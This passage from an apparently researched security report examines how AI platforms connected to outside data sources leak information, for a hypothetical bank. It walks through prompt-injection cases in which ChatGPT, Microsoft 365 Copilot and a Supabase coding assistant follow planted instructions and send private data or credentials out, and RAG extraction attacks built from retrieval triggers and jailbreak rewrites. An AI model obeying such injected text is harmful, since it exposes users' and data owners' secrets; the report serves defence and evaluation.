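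In July, Padilla found that of 464 servers confirmed on the 21st, 106 (23%) would run a tool for a caller with no credentials. Anyone can use such a server without stealing a token, and if the server holds its own key to a database, they can query the database through it.

Padilla gives more prominence to the finding that 380 of 414 servers tested in July (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla's discussion calls these servers unauthenticated, but some required a fixed token or another kind of key. The tests also left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which probably excluded many that use OAuth. The 23% is therefore the better estimate of open access, though it comes from one researcher's sample of a fast-changing population. It is lower than Zhou's 40.55%, but that doesn't show that access became safer between May and July. The two studies found their servers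 in different ways, and a server may show its tools to anyone but require a credential to run them.

### How much one token exposes

Suppose an outside company hosts the bank's client database, which contains 2 million records of borrowers, contacts, emails and complaints. The bank's platform has a token for it, and a thief copies the token. The number of records exposed is at most

min(*N*, *r* × *t*)

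where *N* is the number of records the token can read, *r* is the number the thief can download per hour, and *t* is the number of hours before the token stops working.

The Klue breach gives a realistic value for *r*. Salesforce returns up to 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog. A thousand full requests in 15 minutes would return 2 million records, or 8 million an hour. Attackers get fewer records in practice because some requests fail and others return less than a full page.

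The narrow token in the table can read only the 300 borrowers that the analyst's team handles.

| Token | Records it can read | Hours it works | Most records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | 2,000,000 | 24 | 2,000,000 |
| Broad scope, short-lived | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Broad scope, limit of 5,000 records an hour | 2,000,000 | 24 | 120,000 |
| Narrow scope | 300 | 24 | 300 |

Cutting the token's life from a day to an hour makes no difference here, because the thief could empty the database in 15 minutes. A download limit reduces the loss to 6% of the records, and the narrow scope reduces it to 0.015%. If the thief took the tokens of 500 similar banks from the same platform, the total loss would be a billion records with broad scopes and 150,000 with narrow ones.

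With a narrow scope, the platform can't answer the analyst's questions about other teams' borrowers. The bank could give each team its own token, but a thief inside the platform might copy them all. If a service offers only coarse scopes, the bank can create a user account for the platform with access to only a few tables, and have that account consent to the connection instead of an employee with wide access. In the Klue breach, Datadog found that some of the attackers' queries failed because the account had no permission to read the table. Wide permissions can also expose data without any theft, when a legitimate user questions the model.

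### Making a stolen token harder to use

Short-lived access tokens help most when a thief finds an old one, such as in a log file or a backup. At Klue, the attackers also took refresh tokens, and Datadog saw them use these tokens in some of the affected databases. A service can make each refresh token work only once and issue a new one after each use. If the thief and the platform both use the same token, the second attempt reveals the theft and the service can cancel the connection. This doesn't help if the thief has already downloaded everything.

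A token can also be bound to a cryptographic key. In an OAuth extension called DPoP, the client has a private key and the token contains a hash of the matching public key. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the time and the address it is contacting. The database checks the signature, so someone who copies only the token can't make valid requests.

Binding the tokens to a key might not have stopped the attackers at Klue, because their code ran inside the integration service, which would have needed to use the key. If the service had kept the key in an ordinary file, they could have copied it too. If it had used special hardware that signs requests without releasing the key, the attackers would have had to request signatures through Klue's systems, and would have lost that ability when Klue shut them out.

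Beazley Security (2026) recommends restricting integration accounts to known network addresses. This would probably have blocked much of the Klue theft. Microsoft and Klue both list an address outside Klue's network, and Microsoft identifies it as a source of queries to Salesforce on 11 June. A database that accepted only Klue's own addresses would have refused those queries. But attackers who can run code on a platform's servers could send their queries from there. They would then have to stay inside the platform longer, and its monitoring might detect them.

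### Finding and cancelling tokens

A bank should keep an inventory of its access tokens, because it can't cancel one it has forgotten. For every connected platform, the inventory should record which account consented, what the token can read and when the platform last used it. In its account of the breaches, Microsoft promotes its own software, which flags highly privileged apps and those that nobody has used for 90 days or more. Many of Klue's customers were using its integration, so a list of unused apps would not have led them to remove it. They also couldn't see a forgotten credential inside Klue. After the breach, Klue blocked personal access tokens throughout its GitHub organisation, switched to credentials that expire quickly and added automated scans for exposed secrets.

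Removing an integration may not end a thief's access. Huntress warns that sessions opened with the stolen credentials can continue, and advises customers to consider ending all active sessions in the affected services. FINRA tells firms to revoke the tokens and end related sessions. Some databases verify only an access token's digital signature, without checking with the authorization server that the token is still valid. They accept a revoked token until it expires, so a short token lifetime limits the damage in these cases.

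The bank can test this before a breach. It could connect the platform to a test account, revoke the access, then repeat a query with the old access token and try to get a new one with the old refresh token. The time until both attempts fail is the delay the bank should expect in an emergency. The test should cover every service connected to the platform, since Klue had to disable integrations with nine services.

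Even if the bank had revoked the token quickly, it would have been too late in June 2026, because Klue sent its general alert the day after the theft. The database's host could have acted sooner because it could see the queries as they arrived. Datadog found that the attackers requested many kinds of record and caused a spike in errors, which is unusual for an integration that repeats the same few queries. A host that automatically suspended a token after such a burst could limit the loss, although a patient thief could avoid suspension by keeping to the platform's normal pace.

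## What a question reveals to the outside source: the ChatGPT research connector test

The attackers at Klue needed stolen tokens to get data out, but a platform can also send out private data by itself, in its queries. In 2025, Johann Rehberger tested this with ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the model works alone for ten minutes or more and queries many sources before writing a report. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how material from one connected source ended up in queries to another.

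### What the server's logs showed

Rehberger wrote a small MCP server called Remote Matrix, which logged everything it received. OpenAI accepted custom connectors for deep research only if they had exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". ChatGPT could therefore look things up through a connector but not change or delete anything. This rule didn't keep the user's data private, however, because the server's operator received every search query.

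Rehberger connected ChatGPT to Remote Matrix and to Linear, a service where software teams keep tickets about faults and tasks. The research request, for a table of all open issues with their status, was harmless. ChatGPT proposed a plan and asked whether it should search both sources. The logs later showed that it had sent sensitive information from the Linear tickets to Remote Matrix. It had collected details of a live service and its login credentials from several tickets and put them in a single query.

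Rehberger had made this more likely by planting instructions in Linear tickets and in Remote Matrix's tool description. One instruction told ChatGPT to talk like a caveman, and the server received queries written that way. ChatGPT also read a forgotten ticket from an earlier test of Devin, a coding agent, and began looking for a Slack tool to post a message, although that instruction wasn't meant for ChatGPT.

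The logged leak is therefore evidence of what ChatGPT did under prompt injection. Rehberger reports no run without planted instructions, so the test can't show how often ChatGPT would have sent the credentials anyway. The post also illustrates how queries could include information from emails if a private Outlook mailbox were connected alongside Remote Matrix, but the logs didn't record this.

OpenAI's documentation is better evidence for the ordinary case. In it, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could send information to a connected app as well as retrieve it, and that web searches could use "relevant information accessed from Connectors to inform search queries". Those searches went to Bing and Shopify. Rehberger found that memories ChatGPT had stored about the user might also go to outside tools. The agent can send anything it can read in one source to another. OpenAI may have changed some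 details since, but ChatGPT apps still shared one context when Wang, Jha and Lin tested them in May 2026.

### Four queries and a planned acquisition

Suppose the bank is advising a haulage group that secretly wants to buy the freight company. The analyst asks the platform for a briefing. The platform reads a confidential file containing the plan and sends four queries to the market database's vendor. The right-hand column gives an invented estimate of how much more often a bank asks each question when it is working on a takeover.

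| Query | Times as common before a takeover |
|---|---|
| Who are the freight company's largest shareholders? | 5 |
| Which of its loans must it repay if its owner changes? | 20 |
| What have buyers paid for freight companies since 2024? | 8 |
| How have regulators ruled on haulage mergers? | 10 |

If one in 1,000 companies that banks look up is a takeover target, the vendor starts with odds of 1 to 999. Each query multiplies the odds by its factor:

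(1 / 999) × 5 × 20 × 8 × 10 ≈ 8

The odds are now 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The most revealing query alone would have raised the probability only to 2%. Multiplying assumes the queries are independent evidence, which overstates the result, because a general report on the haulage industry could explain the last two together. Even so, a vendor can learn of the plan from queries that never mention it, and a vendor employee who noticed the pattern could buy the freight company's shares before the announcement.

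This example involves no attack, and the connector worked as intended. If the bank sent each of four vendors a different query, each vendor would learn less, but with a hub, every operator would receive all four queries.

### When the outside source passes the question on

The vendor may not be the only company that reads the query. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in the directory for Anthropic's Claude and found that 189 (39%) had tools that probably call a second AI service. The estimate comes from an assessment of what each tool does, not from observed traffic.

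The 189 connectors had 386 such tools, about 5% of the 7,517 in the directory. A bank that could switch off individual tools would lose few of them, but they might include the ones it wants most. PromptArmor counted 85 that search by meaning and 81 that summarise or answer questions, which is much of what a data node is for. At Glean, a company that sells workplace search, six of eight tools were among the 386. If a node rents its embedding model from another company, that company receives every question.

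Zoom's connector has one such tool, which searches meetings using queries in ordinary language. According to PromptArmor, a query may go to any of twelve AI subcontractors and ten families of models. Each subcontractor has its own rules about where it processes data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. The vendor can also switch models without telling the bank or changing the tool's description, so a hash of the description would stay the same even if the bank's questions went to a new company.

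### When an attacker forces the data out

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to make the platform send data that no legitimate query would contain. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several such attacks that Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, demonstrated on ChatGPT in 2025. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the email, follows the instructions and opens web addresses that carry private data to the attacker. The requests leave from OpenAI's servers, so a filter on the victim's network would not detect them.

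OpenAI had already tried to prevent this. ChatGPT could open only the exact addresses it had received, so it couldn't add private data to the end of one. Babo supplied many complete addresses, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them revealed the data. The same weakness affects any rule that restricts a query's wording but lets the model choose which queries to send. The operator of a market database that accepts only share symbols would still learn something from which symbols the model looks up.

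Babo also made the leak permanent by using a shared file to put instructions in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each message. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector in the same chat, but not from using a connector after memory. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. The research team, Cato AI Labs, had found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, the year before. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) counted that flaw as another case of the lethal trifecta. Like EchoLeak, the new attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Copilot found the email while working on an ordinary request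 and treated its contents as instructions.

The three attacks differed in how the data left:

- Copilot's answer contained an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed private data to an outside server while fetching it.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing of the file sent the data out. As Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended.
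- Copilot ran code that sent data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation promised that the environment for running code had no network traffic in or out.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September. It fixed the other two on 11 and 15 November, at least 83 days after learning of them. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the fixes are on Microsoft's servers and customers need to do nothing. Cato knew of no victims when it published.

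Both companies could block these routes because nobody needed them for ordinary work. Rehberger's credentials leaked through a search query, which a research connector has to be able to send. If the attacker runs the data node or can read its logs, OpenAI can't block that route without disabling the connector.

### Testing an operator's promises with decoys

Outside operators often promise to delete queries or not to share them, but customers can't look inside their systems to check. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to test such promises from outside. In an experiment reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), his team sent AI services about two million prompts containing decoy secrets, also called canary tokens, between July and November 2026.

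*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains how Moore's team traced the fake secrets. Each decoy could be a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, a password, a unique web address or a reference to a private code repository. The team put each one in a single prompt to a single provider and controlled the systems where anyone would have to use it. When somebody tried a key, the team knew which prompt it had come from.

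The services were companies that host models and resellers that pass prompts to them. They were not databases. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the main results:

- Attackers were inside three hosting companies, none of which knew until Moore's team told them. In the largest case, they stole every decoy request sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived.
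- Sellers on a marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected their customers' prompts. One of them tried the decoy passwords by hand from a home internet connection in France.
- A Chinese AI laboratory fetched the secret addresses from more than half of the decoy prompts sent to its models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent storage, the share was about two-thirds.

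Prompts also reached parties that their senders could not have known about. Some prompts that Moore's team sent to American companies hosting the Chinese laboratory's models still reached the laboratory. Another router quietly forwarded part of its traffic to the marketplace, and its operator later told Dragos that it had stopped doing so.

OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes requests among many hosting companies, responded on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. It removed three providers, took 125 endpoints off its Zero Data Retention list and notified all customers who might be affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that OpenRouter said its own systems were not compromised. Customers who had relied on Zero Data Retention at those endpoints can't recover prompts already copied.

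A bank could use the same method on a news node by asking about an invented company with a unique name and a website that the bank controls, then watching for visitors to the site. Moore found something similar when a large American provider kept visiting a secret address for more than two months after a single request to its search service. Using an invented company matters because a decoy question about a real takeover target could start a false rumour and move the target's share price.

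Three things limit the method for databases. A query that consists of only a share symbol and a date has no room for a decoy. A visit shows only that the query reached somebody who used it. If the connector calls other services, the bank would know where it sent the query but not necessarily who leaked it. Most importantly, the absence of a visit proves little. A thief has to try a stolen key to profit from it, but a vendor's employee can deduce an acquisition from four queries and buy shares without touching anything the bank controls. If a snooper acted on one query in 100, the bank would need about 300 decoys for a 95% chance of catching it.

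### Asking a person to approve each query

During Rehberger's test, ChatGPT showed the queries it sent in a side panel. A platform could also ask the analyst to approve each query before sending it. This would probably stop a query that contained a password, but it would do much less to keep the planned acquisition secret, because the analyst would see four reasonable questions, one at a time. Approving dozens of queries would also defeat the purpose of a mode designed to work alone, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often as the number of requests grew.

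An approver needs to see everything one vendor has received about a company, perhaps from several analysts over several weeks. A platform could keep this record and warn when the combination becomes revealing, but someone would have to decide which combinations count as revealing.

Labels such as those in FIDES would block every query to the vendor once the model had read the acquisition file, and the briefing would lose most of its content. The bank can reduce the loss by having the platform send its outside queries before it opens the file, so details from the file can't get into them. The analyst's choice of questions may still reveal the plan. Embrace The Red recommends the simpler precaution of never combining sensitive and untrusted sources in the same research run.

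### Splitting and rewording the question

A platform can also disguise its questions. In *Beyond Local vs. External*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a system that splits a sensitive question into several vaguer ones. A small model on the user's own machines writes the vaguer questions, a larger outside model answers them without seeing the original, and a local model combines the answers.

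Training is a game between two models. The generator proposes several sets of questions, and an attacker model tries to reconstruct the original from each set. The generator's reward for a set *S* made from a question *q* is

*R*(*q*, *S*) = α × quality − β × leakage

Quality is the similarity between the final answer and a reference answer, and leakage is the similarity between the attacker's reconstruction and *q*. The constants α and β set the weight of each. The researchers then train the generator to prefer the set with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. They also keep training the attacker, so that the generator is trained against an attacker that improves.

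The tests of the system used biomedical questions and two pairs of local and outside models. The quality score in the table measures, out of 100, how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

| | Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen-Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, local model alone | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Quality, split questions | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Quality, original question sent outside | 19.2 | 16.3 |
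| Attacker's top guess succeeds, split questions | 18.4% | 11.1% |
| Attacker's top guess succeeds, best earlier method | 19.3% | 12.0% |

In both tests, splitting recovered 58% of the quality that the user gives up by not asking the outside model directly. It improved privacy over earlier methods by less than one percentage point, and the attacker still succeeded on roughly one question in five in one test and one in nine in the other. Yao and colleagues describe the reduction in leakage as significant, but a bank planning a secret acquisition would be unlikely to accept that much risk.

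The results also may not apply to data nodes. An outside language model can explain how takeovers work without knowing which company the bank has in mind, but a news node can't find articles about the freight company unless something in the query identifies them. The platform could request all recent articles about freight companies and select the right ones locally, but this would mean higher fees and a much longer download. Or it could ask about 20 companies each time, so that the vendor has to guess which one is the target. Those 20 must stay the same from one query to the next, because if the platform changed the decoys each time, the vendor could identify the target as the company that kept appearing.

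### Private retrieval

Private retrieval lets a node find and return a document without learning what the client asked for. Sending the question's embedding instead of its words isn't enough, because the node's operator can link embeddings across queries and partly recover the text. Copying the whole collection to the bank would keep the bank's questions private, but owners who sell access usually won't permit it.

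The alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval Against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues, 2026) uses it in two rounds. Suppose a node has four documents, each with an embedding of only two numbers and a number as its content. The bank's question has the embedding (2, 1).

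| Document | Embedding | Score | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2 | 17 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3 | 42 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 8 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 30 |

1. The bank encrypts the 2 and the 1 and sends them. The node does the multiplications in the table without seeing either number and returns four encrypted scores. The bank decrypts them and finds that document 3 has the highest score.
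2. The bank encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The node multiplies each document's content by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results: 0 × 17 + 0 × 42 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 30 = 8. The bank decrypts the 8, which is document 3.

The node can't detect which of the four encrypted numbers is the 1, so it can't identify the document it has returned. It has to process every document in both rounds because it can't rule out any of them as the one the bank wants. Private retrieval is therefore slow, and it takes more computation as the collection grows.

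An early system called Tiptoe reduced the resources needed by sorting documents into clusters and letting the client choose a cluster on its own machine. Its designers reported in 2023 that a search of 360 million web pages took 2.7 seconds and used around 60 megabytes of traffic and about 145 seconds of processor-core time, spread over many servers. But Tiptoe can miss good matches in other clusters, and it assumes that the operator follows the protocol.

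The September 2026 method scores every document and also protects against a dishonest operator. To make this practical, it rounds each number in an embedding to a whole number from −3 to 3 (quantisation), because encrypted arithmetic takes less computation with smaller numbers. On Natural Questions, the same 2.68 million passages that Zou and colleagues poisoned, three of five embedding models kept at least 98.4% of their search quality after this rounding. The other two kept 94.5% and 92.0%.

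A query to a collection the size of a medical reference work took one to three minutes of server time. Searching the research literature behind such a work would take hours. The analyst could wait a few minutes for one decisive lookup, particularly in a research run that already takes ten minutes, but not for each of several dozen queries to a large newspaper archive. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues mention systems that answer in seconds or less, but these rely on an operator that follows the rules or on two operators that don't collude.

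The method also lets the bank detect whether the node has tampered with a reply. The node publishes a short digest of its whole collection in advance, then sends a proof with each result that it used that collection. The bank checks the proof before decrypting the result. A vendor couldn't insert a false article into the bank's results alone, but the check wouldn't catch a forgery that was already in the collection when the node made the digest. A news node would have to update its digest with every new article, and someone would have to inspect the additions for the check to be of much use.

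Private retrieval would largely solve the acquisition problem at the vendor. It would also defeat a planted instruction to put the credit rating into a query, as long as the platform sent the node nothing unencrypted. The node couldn't forward a question it had never seen. The vendor would still know when and how often the bank asked questions. However, the vendor could no longer refuse particular questions or notice a customer copying its archive.

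The vendor would have to install the system, and it has little reason to do so unless customers demand it. Even then, the encryption protects only the search. The platform still has to give the question and the retrieved passages to a model in readable form. If another company hosts that model, the bank depends on the kind of promise that Moore tested with decoys.

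## What users can extract from a connected database: the document extraction experiments

Data also leaks from the database to its users. A customer who saves enough answers from a news node or a market database can stop paying for access. If the collection is private, like the bank's loan files, the same method exposes the people described in it.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a collection an ordinary user can recover. The attacker can only send questions and read the replies. They have no stolen credentials, can't add documents and don't know which model or search software the system uses.

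### What an extracting query has to do

The attacker wants to recover as many different documents as possible with a limited number of queries. He and colleagues count a document *d* as extracted if the text *r* recovered from some reply is almost identical to it:

dist(*d*, *r*) ≤ 0.1

Here dist is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length. A copy with a few typing errors counts as extraction, but a summary doesn't, even if it reveals everything that matters about a patient.

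Each query has three functional parts:

- The retrieval trigger is text that makes the search return documents the attacker hasn't seen yet.
- The extraction instruction asks the model to repeat the documents word for word.
- The jailbreak operator rewrites that instruction so that a model that would normally refuse it complies.

The attacker can prepare the instruction once for each system and then change only the trigger. SECRET, the attack that He and colleagues designed, uses unrelated text to find a first document and then writes triggers that resemble the documents it has already recovered. Documents on similar subjects have similar embeddings, so a trigger that resembles one patient's question about back pain retrieves similar questions. When one area of the embedding space yields nothing new, the attack starts again in another.

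### How much the attack recovered

The researchers built 16 test systems from four models and two collections, with and without an instruction not to disclose stored text. One collection held 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and the other held 1,000 medical questions and answers. The search fetched ten records per query, so extracting a whole collection would take at least 100 queries. The table shows the share of the medical records recovered after 300 queries.

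| Model | SECRET, model told not to disclose | Best other attack, model told not to disclose | SECRET, no such instruction | Best other attack, no such instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 0% | 36.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.1% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.7% | 0% | 48.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.4% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 44.7% |

The instruction stopped the older attacks completely on two models, but it made almost no difference to SECRET. When the researchers ran SECRET on the same models without a collection, it recovered nothing, so the records came from the search rather than the models' training.

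These models were old by late 2026, and the results don't show how often current ones would comply. But a model's refusal protects a data owner only if the owner's replies pass through that model. In OpenMined's tutorial network, each node sends whole documents to the hub, so an attacker who runs the hub needs only the retrieval trigger and can save the documents without tricking any model.

Live services have leaked too. He et al. cite one team that extracted stored text from 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with at most two queries each. Another team found leaks in 618 of 1,331 such services. The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records.

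### Six attacks against four defences

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks, not including SECRET, under identical conditions. They again used medical and Enron collections, and added text from Harry Potter and a Pokémon encyclopedia.

A similarity threshold gave the strongest protection. It makes the search return only passages that are close enough to the question, even if that means returning fewer than usual. Many attacks use odd strings of words that aren't close to anything in the collection. For the best attack, the threshold cut the share of returned passages that were new to the attacker from 61% to 24%.

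The threshold worked less well against IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary questions about the collection's subject. IKEA's share rose from 25% without the threshold to 31% with it, which can happen even when the search returns fewer passages in total. IKEA also got past a language model that screened incoming questions and blocked most of the other attacks, because its questions contain no request to copy anything. But the attacker gets paraphrased answers instead of exact copies.

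A strict enough threshold stopped nearly every attack, but it also made legitimate searches miss much of what they should have found. He et al. found the same problem. At a setting that removed about half of the relevant documents, SECRET still recovered 24.6% of the collection in 100 queries.

Qi and colleagues also improved all six attacks simply by making each new query differ from the attacker's earlier ones. One attack's share of new passages rose from 57% to 72%. Attackers may therefore be able to extract more than published rates suggest.

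### Rewriting and filtering the text

An owner can have a second model rewrite the fetched documents before the answering model receives them. He et al. tested this with GPT-4o mini. In the last column, a judge model compared the answers normal users got with and without the rewriting, so 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Treatment of fetched documents | Records copied almost exactly | Similarity in meaning to the originals | Normal answers judged better than without treatment |
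|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Rephrased | 36.7% | 0.97 | 37% |
| Summarised | 0% | 0.91 | 20% |

Summaries eliminate copying, which would satisfy a publisher worried about its exact wording, but they protect a patient's privacy much less because the summary still includes the illness. They also made most normal answers worse.

Output filters compare each answer with the fetched documents and block it if the two are too similar. SECRET got every answer past these filters by having the model make a trivial change to the text, which the attacker's software then reversed. A stricter filter would also block legitimate answers that quote their sources. A detector of malicious prompts recognised the attacks on only two of the four models, and it also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex, harmless prompts.

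### Membership inference

Some attackers only want to know whether a document is in the collection. Testing for this is called membership inference. A rival lender with a copy of a memo about the freight company could test whether the memo is among the bank's files on troubled loans, and so learn the bank's opinion of the borrower. The attacker must already have a candidate document, so the technique can't uncover records that nobody outside knows about. Publishers can also use it to check whether a node is serving their articles without a licence.

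*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in the collection. The attacker asks questions that depend on details in the document and checks whether the replies follow from its text. The researchers measured success by the chance that the attack gives a document in the collection a higher score than one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, these specific questions scored 0.11 to 0.21 higher than general questions on the same topics. *E-MIA* (2026) describes a similar attack that turns the document into an exam with four kinds of question. The questions look like ordinary reading comprehension, so a filter has little to detect.

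### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An attacker who steals a copy of the search index may get only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, but these can still reveal what the documents say. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained software to turn embeddings back into text. With embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it rebuilt 47.4% of short health-related texts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

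The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, while a chunk in a RAG collection usually has several hundred or more, so exact reconstruction would probably be rarer in practice. A partial reconstruction could still reveal a diagnosis. All the attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) require access to the embedding model or to a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Many platforms use public embedding models, so this requirement is often easy to meet.

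Owners should guard the index as carefully as the documents. They can add random noise to the stored embeddings, though this makes the search somewhat worse. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses another proposal, multiplying every embedding by a secret number. That changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by scaling all the embeddings to the same length.

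### Supabase: a credential that skipped the row rules

All these attacks recover documents that the system could search on the user's behalf. In two cases from 2025, the access rules failed to keep people from data they had no right to see.

Supabase provides databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets a coding assistant query them. The security company General Analysis showed how a customer could use a developer's assistant to read private tables. Willison (2025) described the demonstration on 6 July in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

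Supabase databases can use Row Level Security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each account may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists the three accounts involved:

| Who | What the account could do |
|---|---|
| Customer | Create a support ticket and add messages to it |
| Support employee | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's assistant | Run any command on any table, with no row rules |

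The attacker files a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the developer later asks the assistant to list recent tickets, the assistant reads the planted text, opens a private table of access tokens and posts the table's contents as a new message in the ticket, where the attacker can read them. Willison counted this as another lethal trifecta, with all three capabilities in a single connector.

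Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) objected that MCP doesn't bypass Row Level Security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible because the database enforced its rules, and those rules exempted the assistant's account. The database couldn't detect that the command had originated with a customer. Supabase had no report of any customer losing data this way. In a Hacker News discussion, it complained that General Analysis hadn't followed its disclosure process.

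When Willison wrote, Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode limited to one project. Read-only mode would have blocked the message to the attacker, but it wouldn't stop an assistant with web access from sending the tokens out another way. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, and had experimented with classifiers. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

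Its main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records a business runs on. A developer can follow that advice by testing on made-up customer data, but the bank's analyst needs the freight company's actual loan file.

### Asana: data exposed across customers

Asana, the project management software company, opened an MCP server on 1 May 2025. A fault in the server could expose one organisation's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana found the fault on 4 June, took the server offline, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status page, lists the server as unavailable from 5 June to 17 June.

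Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposed data could include tasks, comments, project details and uploaded files. The exposure was limited to data that an MCP user had permission to see, which probably means a customer's data was at risk only if one of its own MCP users could see it. Asana found no sign that attackers had used the fault or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

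Fixing the code couldn't retrieve data that had already reached another company's platform, so Asana asked customers to check what they had received and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It also offered them logs. Asana reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect manually, according to SANS's *NewsBites*. Asana's incident report didn't describe the coding error, as Lyons noted in *The Register*, so outsiders can't tell which check failed.

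An ordinary question could have triggered this fault. Someone asking about their own overdue tasks could have received a stranger's, and the request would have contained nothing for a filter to flag as suspicious.

### Checking the user's permissions before the search

The most dependable safeguard is to keep documents the analyst may not read away from the model. Each document in the index has a list of the people or groups who may read it. When the analyst asks a question, the platform passes the analyst's identity to the node, which removes every document the analyst may not read before ranking the rest. The analyst cannot extract the removed documents, however the question is worded, because the model never receives them.

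The check must use the identity of the person asking. In the Supabase demonstration, the database checked the assistant's account, which could read everything. The same thing happens when a platform connects to a database through one powerful shared account and relies on the model to decide who may see what. The attack would have failed if the node had checked the permissions of the least trusted person whose text influenced the command, but ordinary databases don't record whose text that was. FIDES's labels are one way to record this.

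Permissions also go out of date. If the index copies its permission lists once a week, an employee who leaves the credit team may be able to search the team's memos until the next copy. Summaries and other texts made from a restricted document need the same restrictions as the original. As Asana's fault showed, a mistake in the code that checks permissions can expose many customers' data at once. After every change to the software, an operator can look for such mistakes by placing a uniquely worded document in one test account and searching for it from another.

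Permission checks don't protect a news node from its own subscribers, who are allowed to read every article, so the owner has to limit how much each subscriber retrieves.

### Limits on queries and documents

SECRET needed 300 queries to recover between a third and a half of 1,000 medical records. If it worked equally well on an archive of a million articles, it would need 300,000 queries to recover the same share. At 0.05 cents a query, the price OpenMined suggests a publisher might charge trading bots, the attacker would pay $150. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the copying would take 300 days, or 30 days for an attacker with ten accounts.

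An owner could instead limit the number of different articles each customer receives. An analyst following one freight company might need a few hundred a year, while someone copying a third of the archive must collect more than 300,000. This limit is harder to enforce when a platform uses one account for thousands of analysts, because the node can't distinguish heavy use by a bank from theft. The platform would have to send a separate identifier for each user, which gives the vendor more information about who is asking what.

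Few papers on defences address leaks that build up over many queries. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. Thirty-one of the attack papers, but only two of the defence papers, dealt with effects across many unknown or adaptive queries, a category that includes mass extraction and broad poisoning.

### Differential privacy

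Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, however cleverly they ask. The owner answers through a procedure *M* that adds randomness. Let *D* be the database and *D′* the same database with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

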